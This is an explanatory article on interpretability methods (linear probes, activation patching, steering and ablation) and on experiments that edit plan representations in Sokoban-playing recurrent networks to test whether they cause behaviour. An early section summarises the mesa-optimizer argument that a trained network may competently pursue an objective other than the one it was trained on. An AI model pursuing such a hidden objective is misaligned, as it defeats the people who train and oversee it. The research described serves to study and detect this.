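# Patching and steering plan representations in neural networks to test whether they cause behaviour

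## Plans inside neural networks and how researchers edit them

A plan representation is a pattern of activations inside a trained neural network that encodes an action or output the network has not yet produced, and that may guide what the network does before then. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Some activations in a chess network might encode a move two turns ahead, and some in a language model writing verse might encode the rhyme word of a line that has barely begun. To test whether a suspected plan representation affects behaviour, researchers edit it while the network runs and check whether later behaviour changes to match the edited plan. They have done this in networks that play Sokoban and chess, in language models that write rhymes and code, and in small transformers that find paths through mazes and graphs.

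A successful edit shows that the activations affect behaviour, but not how the network arrived at the plan. The network may compare possible futures or apply many learned rules.

### Prediction, planning and search

A driver on her way to work has to turn left at a church half a mile ahead. If she expects the next traffic light to be red, she is predicting something outside her control. If she has the left turn in mind, she is representing a future action of her own. That thought may have no effect on what she does, since she might turn there every morning from habit whether or not she thinks about it. She is planning if the thought of the turn affects what she does before it, such as by making her move into the left lane now. She is searching if she considers both the church road and the bypass, estimates how long each would take, and chooses the quicker.

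The same distinctions apply to networks, though researchers define "planning" differently. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define plans as sequences of potential future actions. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The driver's lane change would not qualify on its own, because it involves no evaluation. Language model researchers often use the word more loosely, for any case in which a representation of a later output guides earlier ones.

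Search means generating several possible courses of action, predicting where each leads, and choosing by comparing the results. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the situation to an output without comparing options. "When the church comes into view, move left" is a heuristic, and a driver who follows it ends up in the same lane at the same moment as a driver who planned the turn. An observer by the roadside cannot tell the two apart by watching, but could by changing the plan. Suppose a colleague phones the driver to say that today's meeting is on the other side of town. If she then stays out of the left lane, her plan to turn was causing her usual lane change; if she moves left anyway, the habit was causing it. This test does not show how she formed the original plan. She may have compared two routes, or she may take the church road every weekday without thinking.

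The difference matters for AI safety because of an argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is what they call a mesa-optimizer. Training selects such a network for its results on the training objective, but the network's own objective may be a different one that happened to give the same results during training. The network could then competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations.

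Behaviour alone cannot identify an optimizer under this definition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without doing any search, although its designer did. They expected many networks of their time to work without search too, because developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favoured highly tuned heuristics. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess and Go branch so widely that most positions are new, so Hubinger and colleagues expected search to help there, because it can work out a good move for the position at hand. Their argument was theoretical, and they conceded that it would be hard to establish whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, partly because the tools for looking inside networks were so limited.

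### Activations, features and probes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one using weights learned in training. A list of *d* numbers is also a vector, a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so researchers speak of directions in activation space. In a network that chooses among options, the last layer gives each option a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

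Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector at each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention module, which moves information between positions, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. With normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ in this form:

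h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any layer is therefore the original input vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A vector a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in the sum for every later layer, unless one of them cancels it. Other kinds of networks, including the recurrent network in the first Sokoban experiments, carry their running state differently, but researchers can edit it in the same ways.

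Individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions or learned units in activation space that respond to one interpretable property. A feature for "the agent will turn left here" might involve hundreds of neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one direction for a concept, including a plan, does not show that it is the only one, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere in another form.

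The usual tool for finding such a direction is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, ŷ is the probe's prediction, W and b are numbers the researcher fits on labelled examples, and g converts the scores into a prediction. To look for a plan, the researcher records activations at one moment and labels them with what the network did later. If the probe then predicts the later action in new episodes, the activations contain information about that action.

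An accurate probe may still be computing the plan itself rather than reading it from the network. In a maze with a single exit, for example, a classifier that sees only the maze could learn to work out the route. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training a second set of probes on the raw board position. The more the probes on activations outperform these, the stronger the evidence that the network represents the plan. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

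A probe that passes both checks shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Activations can contain information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear example. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares and treats each square as a token, to count black shapes on a white grid. In the final layers, a probe on a square that contained a shape could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy. Yet when they replaced that square's activations with those from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer.

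The experiment covered one small model and 20 pairs of images, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are. It does show that information can be readable from a network without the network using it. A chess network could in principle contain a perfectly readable representation of its next three moves that has no effect on any of them. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) concluded that researchers have to intervene on a model to measure what it uses.

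### Patching, steering and ablation

In every intervention, the researcher runs the network up to some layer, changes an activation there, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual.

Activation patching replaces an activation h with h′, the activation at the corresponding place in another run:

h ← h′

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the destination) and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the patch doesn't change that information. The choice of prompts determines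 what the experiment tests, and an experiment on plans needs two runs that differ in the plan and in as little else as possible.

What a patch tests also depends on which run receives it. Inserting an activation into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce it, while overwriting the activation in a run that shows the behaviour tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different answers if a network holds the same plan at two sites. If either site is enough to produce the planned action, inserting the plan at one site will produce the action, but overwriting it at one site will change nothing because the other copy remains. If the action requires both sites, inserting the plan at only one will not produce the action, but overwriting it at one will prevent the action. Partial backups do occur in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda mention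 a study in which, after researchers disabled one component, others made up about 70% of its lost effect.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation, multiplied by a strength a:

h ← h + a·v

The vector can be the weights of a trained probe, or the difference between the average activations in two kinds of run, such as runs in which the agent later turns left and runs in which it later turns right. Steering needs no second run to copy from, so a researcher can try to install a plan in a situation where the network would never have formed it. But the edit is less natural. When a is large, the sum may lie far from any activation the network normally produces, and odd behaviour may then reflect damage. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can also shift several features at once, or work through a pathway the network does not ordinarily use. They treat successful steering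 as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher sets the activation to zero or to h̄, its average over many inputs:

h ← 0  or  h ← h̄

Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. In most situations they prefer patching to either, because ablation wipes out everything the activation carried, relevant or not. A narrower version removes only the part of h that lies along one direction w, such as a probe's direction:

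h ← h − (h·w / w·w) w

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed one probe's direction from the residual stream at layer 20, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the test statements. Ablating 16 features that both aligned with the probe and strongly influenced the output changed behaviour on 12.1%. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed it on only 6.8%, so alignment with the probe was a poor guide to causal importance. When an ablation changes nothing, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have used a second copy of the information.

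Probes and interventions test different things, and experiments on plans usually combine them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a variable out and then steering with it is a stricter test than either step alone. An intervention without a probe can show that a layer influences the answer but miss whether the layer holds an accurate count. When Huang and Chang patched middle layers, the answer moved towards the source image's count but often failed to reach it, so the layers had causal influence without an accurate count.

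### A worked example

Take an invented network that turns left or right at a fork. Its last activation consists of two numbers, h = (p, q), and it computes its logits as follows:

logit(left) = 2p + q  
logit(right) = q

The difference between the logits is 2p, so the probability of turning left is 1 / (1 + e^(−2p)). When the goal lies to the right, the activation is (−1, 1). The logits are then −1 and 1, and the network turns left with a probability of 12%. When the goal lies to the left, the activation is (1, 0.5), and the probability is 88%.

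Both numbers differ between the two situations, so a probe on either one would always identify which side the goal is on. The table shows what happens when a researcher edits the run with the goal on the right.

| Edit | Activation after the edit | logit(left) − logit(right) | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1) | −2 | 12% |
| Patch p from the other run | (1, 1) | +2 | 88% |
| Patch q from the other run | (−1, 0.5) | −2 | 12% |
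| Steer with v = (1, 0), a = 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| Set p to zero | (0, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| Set p to its average, 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | +1 | 73% |

Patching p reverses the choice. Although the goal can also be read from q, patching q doesn't change the choice, because q raises both logits equally. In the last row, p is replaced with its average, which is 0.5 if the goal is on the left in three quarters of the dataset. This makes a left turn likely, even though the researcher meant only to delete information, because it replaces the current plan with the dataset's typical one.

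### Controls and measures

An edit can change behaviour just by disturbing the network, so the standard check is to repeat it with random vectors of the same norm (length). Bush and colleagues used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to roughly the norm of the trained probes' vectors. If random vectors produced the new route as often as the trained probe's vector did, that vector's direction would not explain the change. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular plan direction, so the comparison isolates the effect of the edit's size. Ablation experiments use random features as a similar control. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing random features changed behaviour on 0.7% of statements, while removing the 16 selected features changed it on 12.1%.

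Researchers also make the same edit at other positions and layers. Editing a plan for one square of a board, or for the last word of a line, should work at some of them but not others. The planning site is the position and layer where editing the representation of a future output changes that output. If an edit works equally well at squares or words unrelated to the plan, it is probably disturbing the network in general.

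Another control for patching uses a donor run that matches the destination run on the property under test, so the patch should change nothing. Huang and Chang took the activation of a shape from an image with two shapes and inserted it into an image that contained only that shape, in the same place. The count should have stayed at one, but patching in the middle layers changed it to two. The activation evidently carried information about the whole image as well as the shape in its own square. A patch meant to transfer one planned move could also carry other information about the source position, and only a donor run with the same move and a different position would reveal this.

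The way researchers measure an edit's effect can also change their conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that using different metrics or ways of constructing the contrasting input could lead to different interpretations. Game experiments commonly report a success rate, the share of trials in which the edited network does what the edited plan predicts. This rate is easy to understand, but it means little without the rate for the unedited network, which may sometimes take the predicted route anyway. A success rate also misses partial effects. If the invented network always took the more likely turn, an edit that raised the probability of left from 12% to 45% would count as a failure.

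The change in log odds captures such partial effects. The log odds between two outputs are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. Patching p in the example moved them from −2 to +2, a change of 4. Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure for transformers because components add their contributions to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a sum of those contributions. Changes in probability depend more on the starting point. The same change of 4, starting from −8, would raise the probability of left from 0.03% to only 1.8%. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

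The log odds of a planned output rise when that output becomes more likely, but also when its rival becomes less likely. An edit that merely damages the network tends to even out the probabilities, which lowers the rival's probability and can make the edit appear to promote the plan. In the example, setting p to zero raised the log odds of left by 2 without installing any plan to turn left. Researchers should therefore report the predicted output's absolute probability with and without the edit, alongside the change in log odds. This matters most in language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. An edit can multiply the odds of one rhyme word over another by a hundred while both stay below one percent probability, in which case the model will almost always write something else.

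## Steering a Sokoban agent onto a longer route

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. When the player steps into a box, the box moves one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can push but not pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there permanently, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block access to everything behind it. One careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the consequences appear, so researchers often use the game to study planning. Bush and colleagues used boards of eight by eight squares with four boxes and four targets.

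### The agent

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the type of network that Bush and colleagues studied. The DRC is model-free, meaning it learns from rewards which moves to make and has no explicit world model to simulate them with. The game-playing program MuZero has such a model and runs a standard search algorithm on it. Guez and colleagues gave the DRC neither a world model nor a search algorithm and asked whether it would learn to plan anyway.

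Guez and colleagues judged whether the agent was planning by its behaviour. They argued that a planning agent should cope with new levels, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels from the standard set. They then forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network could run for longer on the same board. This improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Learned heuristics might produce the same gain, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

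Their agent had three convolutional recurrent layers. A recurrent layer has a memory, the cell state, which it carries from one step to the next. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every square of the board, combining the activations there with those of the neighbouring squares. The cell state therefore has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers, or channels, for each of the 64 squares. At every step of the game, the network runs through all three layers three times before choosing a move. Each pass is called a tick. Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the standard set.

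### Reading the plan from single squares

Bush and colleagues tested each of their three requirements for planning. They used probes to find the plans, looked for signs of evaluation in how the plans changed from tick to tick, and intervened to test whether the plans influenced the agent's moves.

They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, as a map of routes, and defined two properties for each square. Agent Approach Direction is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each property is UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, or NEVER if the agent won't do this again before the level ends. If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then one square up, Box Push Direction is RIGHT on the box's current square, RIGHT on the next and UP on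 the one after that.

The probe for each property takes as input only the 32 numbers at a single square, so Bush and colleagues call it a 1x1 probe. For each class k, it has a 32-number vector w_k, and the score for that class is w_k · g, where g is the cell state at that square. Most squares on most boards are NEVER, so a probe that always predicted NEVER would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore measured F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a probe's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's squares it correctly identifies. In the second layer, the probes for Box Push Direction had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four directions, and those for Agent Approach Direction had scores between 0.82 and 0.83.

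Probes on the raw contents of the same square scored zero on three of the four directions. This baseline is weak, because a square's contents give no information about the walls around it. The comparison is fairer when both probes use a three-by-three patch of squares. With that patch, the raw-board probe scored about 0.4 for Box Push Direction, while the probe on the second layer's cell state scored 0.93 to 0.94. The larger patch helped the raw-board probe much more than the cell-state probe, which suggests that the network already holds the relevant information at each individual square.

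Bush and colleagues also tested a rival hypothesis, that the agent stores which move it will make at each future step, such as "left in three steps' time". They trained probes on the whole cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1x1 probes but did only a little better than probes on the raw board, so the agent's plan apparently records where things will go but not when.

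The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after successive ticks and steps on hand-designed levels. In one level, the plan at first took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the plan used a longer route that left the corridor free. In other levels, the plan first took two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed only in some levels. These are selected examples, and a learned rule that erases a route wherever it meets an obstacle could account for many of the revisions without the agent comparing options.

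### The intervention

Bush and colleagues tested whether the decoded plans influence behaviour by steering the agent with the probes' vectors. To make a square represent class k, they added the probe's vector for that class, w_k, to the cell state at that square, which raises the probe's score for the class by w_k · w_k.

The researchers built two sets of levels in which the agent could succeed by either a short or a long route. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one region of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand right next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent takes the short route.

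In an Agent-Shortcut level, the researchers add the NEVER vector for Agent Approach Direction to each square of the short path at every step. They also add a direction vector to the first square of the long path, such as DOWN if the agent would enter it moving down, until the agent steps there. In a Box-Shortcut level, they use the vectors for Box Push Direction instead, adding NEVER to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the box's starting square until the agent pushes the box off it. An edit counts as a success only if the agent solves the whole level by the longer route.

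Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, giving 200 per type. They edited one layer at a time. They repeated every experiment with five separately trained probes, and used five untrained probes for the random control vectors. The table gives the average success rates and standard deviations across the five probes.

| Levels | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
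|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | Trained | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 98.8% (± 0.0) |
| Agent-Shortcut | Random | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box-Shortcut | Trained | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 80.6% (± 2.4) |
| Box-Shortcut | Random | 31.5% (± 13.9) | 30.9% (± 25.8) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The trained vectors did far better than the random ones on average, and they did so consistently. But the random vectors worked surprisingly often for a control, and their results varied widely. In the third layer, their success rate in Agent-Shortcut levels averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Five success rates can have that average and spread only if at least one random set sent the agent down the long path in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors may be able to do this simply by disturbing the activations along the short path.

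The Box-Shortcut result in the third layer is cleaner, since the trained vectors worked four times out of five and the random ones almost never did. It also shows again that the layer where a plan is easiest to read isn't always the best one to edit, because the 1x1 probes read box directions most accurately in the second layer, yet editing the third was more effective.

Bush and colleagues also multiplied the vectors by different strengths and added direction vectors to zero to three squares of the long route. Very weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Extra direction vectors helped at low strength and did harm at high strength, which fits this explanation.

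### Blocking a path or changing a plan

The NEVER vectors could have worked without changing any plan. The network might have learned only a local rule against stepping onto squares with a strong NEVER signal. An agent with that rule would turn away from the short path whenever it reached it, and might well end up on the long path because each level has only one other way through. In that case, the edit would show that the network responds to NEVER, but not that it follows a stored route.

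Some of the results favour this reading. When Bush and colleagues added only the direction vectors, without the NEVER vectors, success fell in both types of level, but much further in the Agent-Shortcut levels. They concluded that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance when it plans routes for boxes. The highest success rates in the table therefore depend heavily on the NEVER vectors, the part of the edit most open to a local explanation.

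Against it, Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan four steps into the edited levels and found that it followed the longer route. The edit itself guarantees part of this result. Adding a probe's vector for a class to a square makes the same probe more likely to predict that class there, so the NEVER labels on the short path and the arrow at the start of the long one are not evidence of a new plan. The arrows further along the long route are evidence of one, because nobody edited those squares. Bush and colleagues showed this in a set of examples and did not measure how often it happened.

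The local reading also assumes that NEVER affects only the agent's next step, but it might instead help to build the plan. In a related Sokoban network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that negative activations at obstacles spread backwards along a planned path and erase it. No one has tested whether the NEVER vectors work this way. Bush and colleagues always marked either the whole short route or none of it, but a test could mark only its far end. A signal that erased the path backwards could then turn the agent away at the fork several squares earlier, while a purely local signal would not.

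A third set of levels, called Cutoff levels, avoids the problem because the edits contain no NEVER vectors. The agent starts near a box that stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end of the corridor. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way and enter the corridor. Without help, it solved none of the 200 levels. When Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for a few steps first, it solved the vast majority.

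They then tried to get the same result without the extra time. One edit added a single vector for Agent Approach Direction to the target at the entrance, marking it as a square the agent would step onto on its way into the corridor. Another added a vector for Box Push Direction to the first box's square, pointing out of the way. Both edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, but they worked best in different layers. In the second layer, the edit to the agent's path was highly successful, while the edit to the box's route did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the edit to the box's route was much more successful than the edit to the agent's path.

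The edit to the agent's path marks a square as one the agent *will* enter, and it changes an earlier push of a box on a different square, so it is especially hard to explain as a "do not enter" signal. The network seems to treat the marked step as part of its future route and to avoid a push that would conflict with it. It could do this with a learned rule, such as not pushing a box onto a square the agent needs later, but that rule would still take a planned move as its input.

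### Thinking time and training

Bush and colleagues also tested what the network does while the agent stands still, as it does during the extra steps in the Cutoff levels. They forced the agent to wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 ordinary levels, which gave the network 15 ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. In all three layers, the plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over these ticks. The board did not change while the agent waited, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

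They also built levels like the Cutoff levels, but with corridors of different lengths. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two steps of waiting when it was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. In examples with the longest corridor, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance, and the plan for the first box changed only when the path reached the target at the entrance. A path that grows by a few squares per tick would explain why longer corridors need more waiting.

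This also explains why the edit in the Cutoff levels works. The vector at the entrance supplies the piece of the path that the network would otherwise need several more ticks to produce. With either the vector or the extra ticks, the agent moves the first box out of the way. Of all the experiments, these two give the best reason to think that the network uses these representations to work out its moves, rather than producing them only as a by-product of decisions made elsewhere.

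Bush and colleagues also ran a more indirect test, using versions of the network saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on each version and compared how accurately the probes could read the plan with how many more medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had five steps to wait. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent benefited reliably from waiting only once the plan representations in its final layer were well developed. In a companion analysis, the versions that solved more levels after waiting were also the ones whose decoded plans improved during the wait. We would expect these results if the agent benefits from waiting because it refines its plan. But many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlations are weaker evidence than the interventions.

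The local explanation can therefore account for much of the Agent-Shortcut result, but not easily for the results of the Cutoff edits or the effects of waiting. Those two findings together support the claim that the agent forms plans and acts on them.

### Harder levels and other networks

Hand-made levels with exactly two good routes are an easy test for an intervention, because the alternative is always available. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher one. They trained their own DRC with the same number of layers and ticks, and edited its plans at about 24,000 moments in difficult standard levels. Simply adding the probe's vector was not enough there. They moved the activation h along the probe's vector p just far enough to bring its score up to a chosen value α:

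h ← h + (p / p·p) × max(0, α − h·p)

They also set the scores of all competing classes to zero. If the score was already above α, the formula did not change the activation.

Edits to a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck against a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end like this, which raised the rate to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when any of the three directions could count as a success.

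This is almost the reverse of the shortcut levels, where edits to the agent's path were more successful. The two experiments used different networks and measures, but a likely reason is that they also edited the plan differently. Bush and colleagues suppressed the agent's entire original path, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent or box currently stood. The old plan remained on the surrounding squares, and they suspected that this contradictory information caused some of the failures. If the agent chooses its path mainly by avoiding squares, as Bush and colleagues concluded, a single new arrow would have little effect on that choice.

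The edits to box plans, at least, also work on ordinary difficult levels, but their effects do not last. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to follow a poor plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. The network evidently keeps recomputing its plan from the board, which may be why Bush and colleagues had to repeat their edits from step to step.

Bush and colleagues could also decode plans with probes, and steer with them, in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, a DRC with nine layers and one tick, and a ResNet, which has no memory between steps. In the nine-layer agent, they could decode box plans slightly better from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but editing those plans worked far better in the sixth. They tried only probes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and the results were less clear. They could barely decode the original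 Agent Approach Direction, and got useful results only after limiting it to the next 16 steps.

None of these edits tests whether the agent compares plans before choosing one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for activations that encode how good each plan is, which a network should need to choose the best of several plans. They found none and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They could not rule out that it scores plans in a way their probe missed.

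## Editing the path channels of a Sokoban network

A probe can show that a network holds a plan, but not how the network's weights produced it. After their 2024 paper on probes, Taufeeque's group looked for the plan in individual channels of a DRC and traced the weights that connect them. This work, published at ICLR in 2026, gives a much more detailed account of how the network builds a path and what happens when two paths compete.

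### What the probes found

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan "causally represented" if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can read it from the activations and editing it changes the network's later actions accordingly. They trained their DRC for two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues trained theirs. Taufeeque's network solved 99.3% of unseen standard levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones.

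The probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This is far ahead for Sokoban, where the median solution to a standard training level takes 30 steps.

The probes also helped explain why the agent often walked in a small circle at the start of a level, returning to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave the network time to finish its plan. On difficult levels, the probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, so the agent tended to circle when its plan was still poor. The F1 score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 otherwise.

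Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also made the agent stand still when it was about to circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original route for 30 steps or more. The agent evidently benefited more from the extra computation during a circle than from the movement itself.

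The last part of a DRC, which turns activations into an action, accepts only boards of the size used in training. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small set of probes, the network could play on larger boards and solved some levels with three to four times the usual area. But it failed on simple zig-zag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16 squares, regardless of how much computation time it had, and the probes could not explain why.

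### Plans in single channels

The network has 96 channels across its three layers, and a probe combines many of them using fitted weights. In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels already encode moves, which they call path channels. A high value in a box-right channel at a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. A plan to push a box two squares right and then one down appears as two high values in a box-right channel and one in a box-down channel.

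The researchers labelled the channels by inspecting them, then checked the labels with a regression that predicted each channel's values from the current board and the later moves of the agent and the boxes. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the true values for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels. When the regression used only the current board, the correlation was below 0.2 for every channel.

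These channels belong to the hidden state, whereas Bush and colleagues edited the cell state. The network computes the hidden state h from the cell state c as follows:

h = o · tanh(c)

Here o is a gate, a set of numbers that controls how much of each value passes through. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step reduced the network's performance by 21%. After the same edit to the hidden state, the network could not solve any level, so the hidden state must carry most of the information that passes from one step to the next.

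Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones cover roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because a square can appear in a plan twice. Suppose the agent will push a box right from a square in two steps, and push a box down from the same square in 20. A short-term channel holds the push right, and a long-term channel holds the push down. Until the agent makes the first push, the short-term channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down" at that square. The suppression then ends, and the push down passes from the long-term channel into the short-term channel for "down".

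To act on a plan for a box, the network must compute where the agent should go. An agent-down channel copies the values of a box-down channel, shifted one square up, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Other weights extend the agent's path from there. Four grid-next-action channels, one per direction, then select the move at the agent's current square. Four pooled-next-action channels spread that move across the board, and the final layers output it as the agent's next action.

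### The easiest channels to steer

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by editing the channels at 10,000 moments of play, each time trying to make the agent take a different action than it otherwise would.

| Channels edited | What they encode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | The next action, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | The next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
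| Box movement | Future pushes of boxes | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | Future steps of the agent | 53.2% |

The researchers compare the last two rates with 82.5% and 20.7%, the best-case scores for the probes in their 2024 paper, which were well above the probes' averages. They say the new rates are higher because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan as well as to the path channels. A channel that follows the plan without affecting it can make a probe more accurate, but editing that channel doesn't change the plan.

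The channels with the highest success rates encode the least about the agent's plan. A pooled-next-action channel encodes only the move the agent is about to make, so editing it changes that move but may leave the rest of the plan as it was. A researcher who searched for plan representations by ranking channels on this test would therefore put the wrong ones first.

The same objection applies less strongly to the 86.3% for box-movement channels, because the test measures only the next action. If editing a later part of the path changes the moves that lead up to it, that is better evidence of a plan. Bush and colleagues made edits of this kind at the corridor entrance.

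An ablation shows more clearly which channels carry the plan. On medium-difficulty levels, the researchers replaced the values in a group of channels with values cached from a single step of computation, so that these channels could not build on earlier steps. Editing the 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while editing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the larger number of path channels could explain some of the difference, the researchers repeated the edit on 37 path channels chosen at random. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

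Judging by the counts in the paper's list of channels, the group of 37 includes all eight next-action channels. If so, the channels that gave researchers almost complete control over the next move were among those whose stored values the network needed least. The network can presumably recompute the next action at every step, as long as the path channels still hold the plan.

### Building and erasing a path

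The network builds paths with what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels. A kernel is the small grid of weights in a convolutional layer. With the gates left out, and with the weights combined into one line, the update of a box-right channel R along a row of squares looks roughly like this:

new R(x) = s·R(x) + f·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1)

The weight s maintains the value already at square x. The weight f extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from square x − 1 lands on x and may continue from there. The weight b extends a path backwards, because a box that will move right from x + 1 may have come from x. These weights encode where a box ends up after a push, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue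 straight where they can.

In one level on a 20-by-20 board, the encoder, which turns the image of the board into activations, starts one path segment at the box and another at the target. The plan-extension kernels lengthen both, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The segment from the target soon reaches a junction where it can continue upwards or turn left. Because a box would travel along this segment in the opposite direction, towards the target, extending it upwards fills in a box-down channel and extending it left fills in a box-right channel. The straight continuation gets the larger value, so the segment grows upwards until it meets a wall, turns, and runs into another wall.

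The route is a dead end, and the network places strong negative values at the wall. The same kind of kernel that extends a path with positive values spreads these negative values back along it. The path disappears square by square until the box-down value at the junction weakens. The box-right value there can then rise, and the segment grows to the left until it meets the one coming from the box.

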